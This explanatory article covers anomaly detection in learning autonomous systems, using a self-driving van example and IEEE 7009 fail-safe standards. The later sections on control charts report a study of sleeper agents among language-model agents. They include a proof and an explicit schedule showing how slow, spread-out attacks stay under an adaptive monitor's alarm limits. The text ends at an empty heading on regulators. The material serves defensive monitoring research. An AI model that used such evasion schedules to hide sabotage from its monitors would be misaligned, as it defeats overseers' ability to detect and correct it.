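# Anomalous behaviour in learning autonomous systems: definition, detection and the timing of fail-safe responses

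## What anomalous behaviour is, and the steps from anomaly to safe state

An autonomous system is a machine or program that picks its own actions for long stretches without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, inspection drones, warehouse robots and software agents, which are programs that work through long tasks on a computer step by step. Anomalous behaviour is any departure, harmful or not, from a stated reference for what the system should do or normally does. Engineers watch for it because machines develop faults in service however carefully people design them. The University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations* gives this reason for building anomaly detection into robots.

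The usual protection is a monitor, which watches the system while it runs and can raise an alarm, and a fail-safe response, the action that follows the alarm and takes the system to a safe state. A safe state is one that the system can hold and in which the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anomalies are harder to detect in a system that learns. When a conventional machine starts to behave differently, something has probably gone wrong, but a learning system is designed to change its behaviour. A monitor therefore has to distinguish the changes the system's makers want from those that indicate a problem, early enough for a safe response to work.

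### A van that learns

A hypothetical delivery van drives itself through suburban streets at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its cameras and radar feed a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training on examples. The network estimates where the lane runs and proposes steering and speed. The van also has a simpler, hand-written controller, called the fallback, that can brake and pull over. The fallback takes over when the network can't be trusted.

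The van could learn before deployment or in operation. If it learns only before deployment, the maker trains the network on recorded driving, tests it and freezes the weights before shipping it, so the van runs the same program in June as in January. If it learns in operation, the weights keep changing as it drives. It might adjust its braking to the grip of its own tyres, or shift its lane position after a week of encountering cyclists on the left. Many real arrangements would fall in between, with the maker periodically retraining the network on recordings from the whole fleet and sending out a new version. Each new version is an abrupt change on a known date, which is easier for a monitor to handle than a gradual change with no specific date.

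A learned system can behave differently after deployment even if its weights are fixed. Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robotic Missions*, point out that robots are usually trained in a controlled environment, where they repeat their missions reliably, and that unexpected actions become more likely in new surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a Lorentz Center workshop organised by Marie Farrell and three others, notes that a change in the operating environment can also invalidate earlier verification results, because the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the system keeps learning in operation, both it and its surroundings can change.

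### Fault, error, failure, hazard and harm

Safety engineers use several terms to describe how accidents develop, and they don't all use them the same way. In their taxonomy of dependable computing, Algirdas Avizienis and co-authors define a fault as the underlying cause, an error as the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure as the event in which the system stops delivering the service it should. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, meaning injury or damage.

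In the van, the fault is a loose bolt that lets the front camera tilt. The error is the network's resulting estimate, which places the lane 40 centimetres too far to the left. The failure occurs when the van follows that estimate over the centre line and leaves its lane. With oncoming traffic, the van's position is a hazard, and a collision would be the harm. On an empty road at night, the chain stops at the failure, which may never be reported.

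Other engineers use the same words for different links in the chain. In *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems*, Niedermaier, Heisse and Wagner (2020) tried out an anomaly classification on a real incident at Robert Bosch GmbH. They started from IEEE 1044-2009, a standard for classifying software anomalies, in which a defect is an imperfection in a work product and becomes a fault only when running software encounters it. They roughly map Avizienis and co-authors' fault, error and failure to defect, fault and failure. The loose bolt would then be a defect and the wrong lane estimate a fault, so two teams that both report "a fault" in the same van may mean different things. Niedermaier and colleagues did the study because such misunderstandings between teams were slowing repairs and feeding arguments about blame. This section uses the Avizienis order.

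The word "fault" does not quite fit learned components, because they can deviate from required behaviour with no part broken. A missing training example, for instance, has no location in the machine where a mechanic could repair it. Matthew Gadd of the University of Oxford, writing about road vehicles in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, attributes deviations in hand-written systems to an incomplete rulebook, which leads the vehicle into situations that nobody provided for. In learned systems, he attributes them to gaps in the training scenarios, or to a shift between the training data and the world the vehicle meets. His examples include parked and moving vehicles that hide the kerb from a laser that has to detect it, and a straight road with few junctions, which looks on radar like two strong parallel lines, with little to show how far along it the vehicle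 has come.

Researchers also disagree about how "anomaly" relates to these words. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues report that some authors use it for faults that nobody has encountered before, while others treat an anomaly as a symptom that any fault, known or unknown, can produce. Their own, wider definition covers any deviation from the expected behaviour, performance or state of the robot and its environment that may affect the mission, even when the robot has no fault and only its surroundings have changed. Niedermaier and colleagues go further and treat failure, fault and defect as three kinds of anomaly.

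The symptom reading is the most useful for monitoring, because a monitor cannot observe causes directly. It receives sensor readings, commands and positions, and can detect when they depart from some reference. The departure may appear at the error (the camera and the radar disagree about the lane) or only at the failure (the van is over the line), and sometimes no fault caused it. An anomaly is therefore an observation about behaviour, and the five other terms describe its possible causes and consequences.

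### Anomalous compared with what

Behaviour can be called anomalous only relative to a stated reference, which may be a specification, past data, a model's prediction, or the behaviour of similar systems. For example, if the van drives at 54 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, it violates the traffic rules, but its speed is ordinary compared with last month's recordings, in which it did the same every morning.

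A specification lists what the system must and must not do, ideally in a form that a program can check while the system runs. In one of the case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, set in a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator against limits taken from standards for collaborative robots. In another, on a robotic arm that grasps space debris, engineers wrote 20 requirements, injected faults, and found that their monitors could detect them. Checking against a specification detects known faulty behaviour even when it happens every day, and gives the operator a reason for the alarm. Many specifications have the form "if these assumptions hold, the system guarantees this". A monitor can check the assumptions too, and can detect a broken one, such as heavier rain than anyone tested, before any guarantee fails.

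A specification covers only what someone has written down. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), includes the objective that developers define acceptably safe behaviour for the platform. This is reasonable but in places very hard to do. The workshop participants give the example that a robot might need to "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate", a property that is hard to define exactly. Requirements can also appear to be met when they are not. The debris experiments exposed gaps between what held in simulation and what the physical hardware could do.

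Detection based on past data needs no such list. Engineers record the system while it is healthy, fit a statistical description to the recordings and compare new behaviour with it. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian mixture model, which describes healthy sensor readings as a blend of bell-shaped clusters and can pick out abnormal ones without prior knowledge of what the abnormality might be. However, the method assumes that the recorded behaviour was healthy. If the van was already passing cyclists too closely when the engineers recorded it, the model will count close passing as normal. A good manoeuvre that is new will also look as abnormal as a bad one.

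The third reference is a prediction. Given the van's speed and steering angle, a model of its motion predicts where it should be a tenth of a second later, and a large gap between that and the measured position suggests a slipping wheel, a faulty sensor or a wrong estimate. Gadd describes a simple case from radar-based motion estimation. Road vehicles cannot move sideways, so a match between two scans that implies sideways motion is almost certainly false, and the system can discard it. Prediction works from the first minute with little data, and it adjusts to circumstances because the model predicts different motion at different speeds. But it needs a good model. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues doubt that the approach scales to complicated machines; for a walking robot with cameras, engineers would have to model every actuator in nearly every state, along with all the relevant visual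 conditions. Even a perfect motion model would not detect a van driving smoothly to the wrong address or over the centre line, because its movement would still match the prediction.

Finally, one can compare the van with other vans of the same type on the same street that morning. If they all slow down on the bridge, the cause is probably the bridge rather than a particular van, but if only one does, the cause is probably that van. The comparison also reveals slow wear, which the van's own history can hide because each week looks much like the week before. It does not reveal faults that all the vans share. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary, notes that basic redundancy gives no protection against systematic failures, because both copies of a component behave wrongly in the same way. Similarly, when every van in a fleet runs the same learned weights, a bad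 update from the maker changes them all at once and none of them stands out.

The references miss different anomalies, which is a good reason to use more than one. The hand-written rule detects habitual speeding that the statistical model treats as normal, while the model detects odd vibrations that no rule covers. But each added reference is another source of alarms, and some references must change as the system keeps learning.

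### Single events, odd settings and patterns

Anomalies also differ in how much behaviour a monitor has to see before there is anything to notice. Data analysts commonly distinguish three cases.

A point anomaly is a single action or reading that is out of range by itself, so it can be detected from one value. For example, the van brakes at full force on a dry, empty road.

A contextual anomaly is behaviour that is anomalous only in some settings. Driving at fifteen metres per second is normal on a main road but alarming outside a school at half past three. To detect this, the monitor needs the context as well as the speed, so it depends on a map, a clock, or a camera that can recognise children.

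A collective anomaly is an unusual sequence of items that are each normal on their own. For example, each of the van's steering corrections is small and well within its usual range, but for the past minute they have alternated steadily between left and right. Software agents produce many anomalies of this kind. An agent with permission to read customer records may open one hundreds of times a day, but it is unusual for it to open them one after another in alphabetical order all night.

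Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues instead sort robot anomalies by the data the detector uses, into spatial ones (an obstacle in an image), temporal ones (an odd change in speed or energy use over time) and combinations of the two. Under both schemes, long patterns are the hard ones to detect. They note that established signal processing can already capture or filter a sudden jump in a signal, and that a robot's feedback controllers may cancel it out. It is harder to find methods that can retain and quantify patterns across long, complicated series. Any detector, however good, must also wait for enough of a long pattern to occur, so it can't recognise a weave from its first half-second.

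### Anomalous and harmful are separate questions

An anomaly is a departure from a reference, and harm is injury or damage. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. "Harmful" in the table includes behaviour that creates an unacceptable risk, whether or not an accident follows.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | The van keeps to its lane on its daily route. | The van passes a row of parked cars at 15 m/s, as it does every day, too fast to stop for a child who steps out. |
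| **Anomalous** | Roadworks close a street, and the van takes a turning it has never taken and arrives on time. | The tilted camera sends the van over the centre line. |

Learning routinely produces harmless anomalies. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues describe a robot that plans its motion by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from trial and reward. When something in the environment changes, the robot may plan a path it has never used and still reach its goal in about the same time. They consider this an inconsequential anomaly.

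Behaviour that is normal for the system but harmful is less intuitive and probably matters more. The car industry has a standard for it, ISO 21448. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety vocabulary in Chinese engineering, the standard deals with unreasonable risk that arises from the limits of a function, or from foreseeable misuse, without any failure of the system. The van beside the parked cars has no fault in the ordinary sense. Every day it does what it learned to do, so a monitor that compares its behaviour with its own past will never flag it.

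A little notation from accelerator safety makes the problem plain. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, writes $\Omega_{op}$ for the set of states that count as normal permitted operation and $\Omega_{safe}$ for the set of safe states, with

$$\Omega_{op} \subseteq \Omega_{safe}.$$

Every normal state is safe only because the designers drew the normal region $\Omega_{op}$ inside the safe region $\Omega_{safe}$. Some abnormal states can also be safe, so a monitor that raises its alarm when the machine leaves $\Omega_{op}$ may do so while there is still time to respond. If a statistical model instead learns a normal region $N$ from recordings of the van, nothing guarantees that $N \subseteq \Omega_{safe}$. The parked-car habit lies in $N$ but outside $\Omega_{safe}$, so a monitor that uses $N$ raises no alarm for it.

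### Rarity or consequence

The van's dangerous habit is a daily one, so behaviour can be dangerous without being rare. The detour around the roadworks shows that it can also be rare without being dangerous. If the van issues ten steering commands a second for eight hours, it issues 288,000 in a day. A rule that flags the rarest one in 100,000 will flag about three commands a day even when nothing is wrong with the van, because some commands will always be rarer than the rest.

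There is a reasonable case for defining anomalies by their consequences alone, regardless of rarity. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) takes a similar approach. It calls for a demonstration that monitoring will identify any behaviour that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement, and for evidence that the response is safe enough. This does not cover behaviour that threatens no safety requirement, however unusual it looks. With such a definition, operators would see fewer pointless alarms, and the harmful habit would count as an anomaly, which seems right.

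A monitor that classifies behaviour by its consequences must either wait for them or predict them. The predictions have to cover routes to harm that the designers did not foresee, which are the ones people most want a monitor to catch. By contrast, a program can compute rarity immediately from data it already holds, without a theory of what might go wrong. For example, a vibration that no van in the fleet has produced before is worth investigating even if no one can yet say what it would cause.

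Keeping the two questions separate seems better than choosing between the definitions. A monitor can determine immediately whether behaviour departs from a reference. Whether the departure matters is a judgement about consequences, made after the alarm. Consequences should still guide the choice of references. To catch the van's harmful habit, the engineers work out the stopping distance beside parked cars and write a speed limit into the specification, which makes the van's daily behaviour anomalous against that limit.

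### IEEE 7009-2024 and the project on interventions

IEEE 7009-2024, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, deals specifically with fail-safe design for this class of machine. IEEE approved it on 20 May 2024 and published it on 5 July. IEEE (2024) describes it as a practical, technical baseline of methods and tools that developers, users and regulators can draw on for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group behind the standard, calls it a requirement-based framework in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short introduction to the literature that the group collected.

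The project began in 2017 and belongs to a family of IEEE standards on the ethics of autonomous systems. According to the original request, in the copy held by StandICT.eu, the standard was needed because systems that keep operating after a malfunction cause harm. It was also meant to provide procedures to measure and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The scope statement of the published standard contains no such scale. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written while the standard was being developed, identifies three sources of these failures: the natural stresses of the operating environment, the system's inadequate models of that environment, and worn components. Of the three, learning systems make the problem of inadequate models worse.

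IEEE's public description does not define anomalous behaviour, though the IEEE catalogue record lists "Anomalous Behavior" and "Onset Of Behavior" among its index terms. Readers who need the official wording can get the full text free through the IEEE GET Program.

A second IEEE project, P7009.1, deals more directly with the alarm and what follows it. Its full title is *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, subtitled "Interventions in the Event of Anomalous Behavior". Its stated scope is a set of capabilities that help systems already in operation stay free of unacceptable risk. An organisation would build these capabilities into its safety management system, the standing arrangements by which it handles risk day to day, and use them as a basis for intervening when a system behaves anomalously. So 7009-2024 concerns the design of the fail-safe mechanism,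 while P7009.1 concerns its use in operation. The *7009X Evidence Base* (2024), the list of literature that the working group released, already reflects this change of emphasis. According to Wallace, the searches for the original standard used terms such as "anomaly", "detect" and "fail-safe", while those for its first extension used "near miss", "incident", "domino" and "safety management system".

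IEEE authorised the P7009.1 project on 12 November 2024 and lists it as active. The project's page gives no approval or publication date for the standard. Neither scope statement mentions how fast an intervention must be.

### From onset to safe state

Whether an intervention works depends on its speed. To discuss that speed, we need names for the moments between the first departure from normal behaviour and the end of the danger. Five of these moments occur in sequence, and a sixth is the deadline.

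| Moment | What happens | In the van |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, $t_0$ | Behaviour first departs from the reference | With the camera tilted, the van starts to edge left of its lane position |
| Alarm, $t_A$ | The monitor reports the departure | The gap between camera and radar passes a set limit |
| Decision, $t_D$ | A rule or a person selects a response | The software selects "brake and pull over" |
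| Start of response, $t_R$ | The response begins to act on the world | The fallback has the controls and the brakes bite |
| Safe state, $t_S$ | Remaining risk is acceptable and the system can hold it | The van stands at the kerb with its hazard lights on |
| Harm, $t_H$ | Injury or damage would occur if nothing intervened | The van would meet oncoming traffic |

Detection delay is $t_A - t_0$, and time to harm is $t_H - t_0$. The protection works if

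$$t_0 \le t_A \le t_D \le t_R \le t_S < t_H.$$

Onset is the start of the anomalous behaviour, which may come long after the fault. The bolt could have been loose for weeks before the camera moved. An intermittent fault, one that comes and goes, has several onsets, and investigators often work out the time of even a single onset only afterwards, from the logs. Some engineers include a time limit in the definition of detection. In Microchip's glossary, a fault counts as detected only if a safety mechanism finds it within a prescribed time.

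The decision can take microseconds or minutes, depending on whether software or a person makes it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* scores its case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk and how quickly a human would have to take over if the system requested it. All the cases scored 4 or 5 for risk, but for take-over time some scored 5 and others 1 or 2. These are one group's subjective ratings, but they fit the general point that the severity of a possible accident is a poor guide to how long people have to prevent it.

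The danger continues between the start of the response and the safe state. This period is short for a van that can stop, but for a drone inspecting an underground mine, another of the workshop's cases, it may last most of a flight. Satellite positioning is unavailable underground, and when the drone loses its signal it has to retrace its path and land while avoiding walls, equipment and people. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* distinguishes a fail-safe system, which may end the hazardous operation altogether, from a fault-tolerant one, which is meant to keep performing its required function despite an internal failure. The drone needs some fault tolerance to reach a safe state, because it has to keep flying until it can land.

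Unlike the times in the other rows of the table, $t_H$ in the last row is not observed when the protection works, so it is an estimate of when harm would have occurred. For some systems, it isn't a single moment. If a software agent wrongly deletes records, each deletion adds to the damage, so its owner has to decide how much loss counts as harm and may find it more natural to measure the margin in actions than in seconds.

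Repair lies outside the chain. Niedermaier and colleagues stress that operators first regain control as quickly as they can, with whatever reaction is effective, and look for the defect and remove it only when the system is back in a controlled state. In the van's case, no one needs to know about the bolt until the van has stopped at the kerb.

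## Telling normal adaptation from an anomaly

Suppose the maker of the delivery van records its driving in January and sets the monitor to raise an alarm whenever the van's driving falls outside the recorded range. Over the spring the van learns to keep further to the right, to leave room for cyclists. By June the monitor raises an alarm on every trip, although nothing is wrong. The maker could widen the range, but the monitor would then miss a fault that moved the van equally far. The maker could instead keep updating the range to match the van's recent driving, but the range would then also adjust to a fault that developed slowly.

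### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

People who analyse data streams call any lasting change in a stream's statistics "drift", and commonly classify it by how it arrives. Without an adjective, "drift" usually means a gradual change.

Sudden drift happens between one reading and the next, for example when the maker installs new weights overnight or a mechanic fits new tyres. Engineers can often tell from a log of updates and repairs whether somebody intended the change.

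In gradual drift, no single day looks different from the day before. As tyres wear and a camera mount loosens, the van's learned lane position creeps sideways, but healthy learning can produce the same gradual shift.

Some drift recurs, such as the changes caused by snow in winter or school traffic in September. A monitor that uses only the last month of data treats the first snowfall of each winter as new. Engineers can store a separate reference for each known condition and switch between them, but then the monitor has to detect which condition applies.

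### Surroundings, component or objective

A change in the van's behaviour may come from its surroundings or, if the van learns in operation, from the network itself, and engineers cannot tell which from the speed of the change. They can find out by replaying January's recordings through June's network. If the network outputs the same steering as it did in January, the change probably comes from the surroundings, but if the steering differs, the network has changed.

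The system's objective, the goal or score it works towards, can also change. Say an update increases the penalty for late deliveries in the van's score. The van may then pass cyclists more closely, even on a familiar street. A replay would show that the steering had changed, but not why. Engineers would have to examine the trade-offs the van now makes, for instance whether it passes cyclists closely only when it is running late.

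The repair depends on the source of the change in behaviour. If the surroundings are new, the system may need more training or a smaller operating area. If the network has learned something bad, the operator can restore its previous version. If the objective has changed without explanation, the operator also needs to find out who or what changed it.

A software agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) write that an agent's behaviour can change when its context (the text it is working from), tools, underlying model or environment changes. Their simulation includes a changing environment, agents that learn, and one agent that turns against the others.

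### Fixed and adaptive control charts

A control chart plots one measurement over time against an upper and a lower limit, and any point outside the limits raises an alarm. Walter Shewhart devised it for factories, where a machine that works properly keeps making parts of the same size. Helm and colleagues applied it to a group of five software agents whose behaviour was supposed to change.

Each agent consisted of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, and a database of questions and answers as its memory. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The other ten had answers that could change, like the weather or a share price, and did so with probability 0.04 at each step. Every agent started with a different share of the answers. At each step an agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and stored the useful replies. If another agent held the current answer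 to a changing question, asking was the only way to learn it.

The agents needed to learn, because their accuracy on the changing questions fell to chance level, about 20 per cent, when they permanently kept their first answer to each question. Their accuracy stayed substantially higher when they stored new answers and favoured recent ones.

To draw a chart, the researchers had to reduce the whole group's behaviour to one number per step. They put the same questions to every agent and converted the replies into lists of numbers, so that similar replies lay close together. They then measured how far apart the group's replies were at every pair of steps, and placed the steps along a line so that steps with similar behaviour sat near each other. The position on that line is the monitored value $S(t)$. The chart raises an alarm when $S(t)$ falls outside

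$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over some reference period and $k$ sets the width of the limits.

The fixed chart used limits calculated from steps 100 to 300 throughout. As the agents kept learning, $S(t)$ fell below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated false alarms. The adaptive chart recalculated its limits at every step from the latest 200 steps, and $S(t)$ mostly stayed within them.

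The researchers then added a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set moment and then works against the group. From step 400, the probability that it answered questions with a planted phrase rose to 0.75. When the rise took 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the attack and $S(t)$ again stayed mostly inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting damage, gradually reducing the honest agents' accuracy to a lower level where it stayed, whereas accuracy dropped sharply after the fast attack but partly recovered.

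Those are single runs, but the researchers also ran 100 simulations each with no attack, with an attack that built up over 100 steps, and with one that built up over 800. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple rule that imitated its answers. The faster attack produced clear spikes in alarms with limits at two, three or five standard deviations. The slower attack produced fewer alarms at every setting, and at five standard deviations the chart behaved almost as it did with no attack.

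Larger simulations, with up to 100,000 agents and 500 questions, gave more mixed results. In one set, 100 sleeper agents in a population of 100,000, with each agent in contact with about 1,000 others, got the planted phrase into the memories of 57 per cent of the honest agents. The chart raised alarms at only 0.65 times the rate of matched runs without sleepers. With the original 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every honest agent, but in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times normal, a statistically significant increase. An operator would still have trouble noticing this increase without an attack-free copy of the system for comparison.

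The researchers also ran the charts retrospectively. They calculated each position on the line from the complete run, so it depended partly on later behaviour. To use the method online, an operator would have to fix the coordinates from an early reference period, and an adversary active in that period could influence them.

### Why a moving baseline misses slow drift

Simple arithmetic shows that the adaptive chart's weakness does not depend on language models. Let $x(t)$ be the van's average position in its lane on trip $t$, measured in standard deviations of its normal variation. Assume one standard deviation is 2 centimetres, and ignore noise. If the van moves by $d$ standard deviations on each trip, then $x(t) = dt$.

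A fixed baseline at zero, with a limit of 3 standard deviations, flags legitimate learning of $d = 0.01$ after 300 trips, when the van has moved 6 centimetres.

A moving baseline $b(t)$ shifts a fraction $w$ of the way towards each new reading:

$$b(t) = (1-w)\,b(t-1) + w\,x(t).$$

The monitor compares each reading with the baseline as it stood before that reading, so the gap it measures is $g(t) = x(t) - b(t-1)$. Substituting gives

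$$g(t+1) = (1-w)\,g(t) + d.$$

On each trip the drift adds $d$ to the gap and the baseline closes a fraction $w$ of it. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, at $g = d/w$. With $w = 0.01$ the gap levels off at $100d$, so it can pass 3 only if $d$ is greater than 0.03.

| Drift per trip (standard deviations) | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline, $w = 0.01$ | Distance moved in 1,000 trips |
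|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Alarm after 300 trips | Gap levels off at 1; no alarm | 20 cm |
| 0.0299 | Alarm after 100 trips | Gap levels off at 2.99; no alarm | Almost 60 cm |
| 0.04 | Alarm after 75 trips | Alarm on trip 138 | 80 cm |

In the middle row, the van moves almost 30 standard deviations without triggering an alarm, which is further than the 40-centimetre error that took it over the centre line when its camera tilted.

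A smaller $w$ gives the baseline a longer memory, which lets it catch slower drifts. But $w$ must be at least 0.0033 for the legitimate learning in the top row to pass, and any harmful drift at the same speed then passes too. The moving baseline responds to the speed of a change, so no choice of $w$ can distinguish two changes that happen equally fast.

With ordinary variation added, a drift that holds the gap at 2.99 would exceed the limit on about half of all trips, so a fault has to develop much more slowly than 0.03 a trip to stay hidden. Legitimate learning would also raise the false alarm rate from one trip in 370 to roughly one in 44, assuming the variation is normally distributed.

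### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues make the argument precise for their adaptive chart, starting with a sudden, permanent shift. Once a full reference window of $W$ steps has passed, the window contains only values from after the shift, so the probability of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. That rate is about 0.27 per cent per step for three-standard-deviation limits, a long window and normally distributed variation.

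In practice the chart may have far fewer than $W$ steps to detect a shift. The paper approximates the gap, $n$ steps after a shift of size $\delta$, as $(1 - n/W)\,\delta/\sigma$. For a shift of four standard deviations and a window of 200, the gap would stay above three for 50 steps. But this approximation ignores the larger spread of a window that mixes old and new values, which widens the limits. With the extra spread included, the typical gap drops below three after about eight steps. This does not affect the proof for the period after the window.

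The main theorem concerns slow attacks, and it rests on five assumptions:

1. Without an attack, the monitored values are independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution.
2. Extreme values are rare, in the sense that the tails of the distribution shrink at least as fast as those of a bell curve.
3. Up to some total number of false answers, the distance the group moves is proportional to the number expected, within constant factors.
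4. With more sleeper agents, that distance varies less around its expected value.
5. If sleepers give false answers at rate $p$, each step changes the monitored value by a drift of at most order $p$ plus random fluctuations of order $\sqrt{p}$.

Given these, an attacker can choose any set of false answers, any target distance $\delta$ up to a system-dependent ceiling, and any acceptable chance of failure. With enough sleeper agents, some schedule of false answers moves the group further than $\delta$ with the required confidence, while the alarm probability stays as close as the attacker likes to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

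The proof constructs the schedule. The sleepers spread their attack over $L$ windows and give false answers at the constant rate

$$p_L = \frac{2\delta}{C_1 L W},$$

where $C_1$ is the lower constant of proportionality in assumption 3. Multiplied by the $LW$ steps of the attack, this gives $2\delta/C_1$ false answers per sleeper, however large $L$ is. By assumption 3, the group therefore moves as far in a long attack as in a short one. But as $L$ grows, the share of the attack inside any one window shrinks towards zero, and the chart has less and less to detect. The attacker pays only in time.

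The argument depends most on assumption 3, which implies that ten false answers spread over a year move the group about as far as ten in a day. A group that forgets or corrects false answers would break this assumption, because it could undo a very slow attack as fast as it arrived. Helm and colleagues state assumptions 3 to 5 as conditions, without deriving them from how the agents behave. They also acknowledge that assumption 1 fails in their own simulation, where the values drift even without an attack. They say the results extend to processes in which the dependence between values fades with time, though the mathematics is harder, but the paper does not include that proof.

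| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An adaptive chart is no more likely than usual to raise an alarm once a sudden shift fills its window | Proved under assumption 1, if only the average shifts |
| Enough sleeper agents, acting slowly enough, can evade an adaptive chart | Proved under assumptions 1 to 5 |
| A fixed chart flags legitimate change larger than its limits | Proved for a long enough reference period |
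| For any particular slow attack, some detector can catch it | Conjectured |
| No monitor can both accept legitimate learning and catch every adversary | Conjectured, under conditions the paper leaves open |

In the paper's theorem on the trade-off between learning and security, the adaptive chart accommodates learning but misses slow attacks, while the fixed chart catches slow attacks but does not accommodate learning. The appendix proves only the two failures. The two successes are doubtful as general claims, because an adaptive chart will flag legitimate learning that happens quickly, and a fixed chart will miss an attacker who stays inside its limits.

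The conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off is plausible for monitors that see only behaviour, but it looks too strong for a monitor with independent knowledge of what is right. Forty of the 50 answers in the simulation never changed, so a monitor that stored those answers could spot the planted phrase at any speed of attack. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even when a monitor can read an agent's reasoning or memory, though they call this an open question. The practical ways to avoid the trade-off all use some information besides recent behaviour.

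### Monitoring error instead of change

In the slow attack, the honest agents' accuracy kept falling while the chart raised no alarm. A monitor could therefore track how often the system is wrong instead of how much it has changed. Statisticians call the severity of a single mistake its loss, and the average loss the risk. If a van learns to drive in a different part of its lane and makes no more mistakes than before, its risk is the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

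*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies this to models that update themselves on the data they receive in service. It extends an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which monitored a model with fixed weights, to a sequence of updated models, taking each loss from the version in use at the time. As data arrive, the monitor updates a lower bound on the risk in service and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original model's risk. For example, if the original network misjudged the lane in at most 3 per cent of test cases, the monitor raises an alarm when the data show with enough confidence that the adapted network is wrong more often than that.

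Calculating a loss normally requires the correct answer, which a van on the road doesn't have for the position of the lane. The paper derives a version of the test that works without correct answers. Any such method has to infer mistakes from the system's own outputs, such as its confidence, so it could fail if the network becomes confident in wrong answers. A running average over a long period also reacts slowly to a rise in errors. If the van is wrong 2 per cent of the time for 10,000 decisions and then 10 per cent of the time for 1,000, the average over all 11,000 is only 2.7 per cent.

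Another approach is to specify in advance which changes are expected. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI, builds on conformal p-values, which rank a new score against earlier ones. If the score is the size of the network's error, the p-value is roughly the share of earlier errors at least as large as the new one. As long as new data resemble the old, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor repeatedly bets against this even spread, and its accumulated winnings, called a martingale, are unlikely to grow large unless the data have changed.

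The paper's contribution is to give the earlier scores unequal weights. With errors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ on record, a new error $V_{n+1}$, and weights $\tilde w_i$ that add up to 1, a simple form of the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \tilde w_i \,\mathbf{1}\{V_i \ge V_{n+1}\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Equal weights give the ordinary version. Now suppose a fifth of the van's recorded trips were at night and in winter half of them are. The engineers can give each night recording 2.5 times its former weight and each day recording 0.625 times. Longer nights then cause no alarm by themselves, but unusually large errors for that mix of day and night still do.

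If the weights describe the acceptable change incorrectly, the monitor may raise alarms about harmless changes or fail to flag harmful ones. An error monitor also covers only the errors that someone chose to measure. For example, a monitor that scores only lane estimates will not detect a problem with a van that estimates its lane perfectly but passes cyclists too closely.

### Frozen references, outer limits and approval

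Engineers can also keep a frozen reference beside the moving baseline, which catches abrupt changes but absorbs slow ones. Slow changes add up against the frozen reference until they cross its limit. Legitimate learning will eventually cross that limit too, so crossing it might prompt a review instead of an emergency stop. If the van drifts by 0.01 standard deviations a trip and reviewers reset the reference at each review, it would come up for review every 300 trips. The resets are the weak point, because reviewers who accept a small harmful shift each time recreate a moving baseline by hand.

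A different statistic still needs a frozen reference. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that a chart of single readings ignores. But Helm and colleagues point out that it too absorbs slow drift if its reference comes from recent data. With a fixed reference, they note, it adds up legitimate learning and produces the familiar false alarms. They suggest running a windowed CUSUM and an adaptive chart together, because an attack timed to evade one may not evade the other. They did not test the combination.

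A fixed outer limit is a rule in the specification, like the speed limit beside parked cars, and it applies whatever the van has learned. If the van may move at most 20 centimetres (10 standard deviations) from its January position, the drift of 0.0299 standard deviations a trip reaches the limit on trip 335, while a check against the moving baseline never raises an alarm. The van can keep learning inside the limit, but a fault that stays inside it also goes undetected. Engineers also need a measurable quantity to limit, such as lane position, and this is harder to find for an agent's choice of which emails to send.

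Finally, the maker can stop the system from adopting changes by itself and release them only as tested new versions, keeping a previous version to return to. The fleet then adapts more slowly, and the tests can miss problems in situations they don't include. Small losses can also accumulate. If the maker accepts any version whose error rate is at most half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's, ten updates can raise the rate by five points, so the maker should compare each version with the original as well as the last one. Approval also doesn't protect against changes in the surroundings after release.

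### How regulators draw the line

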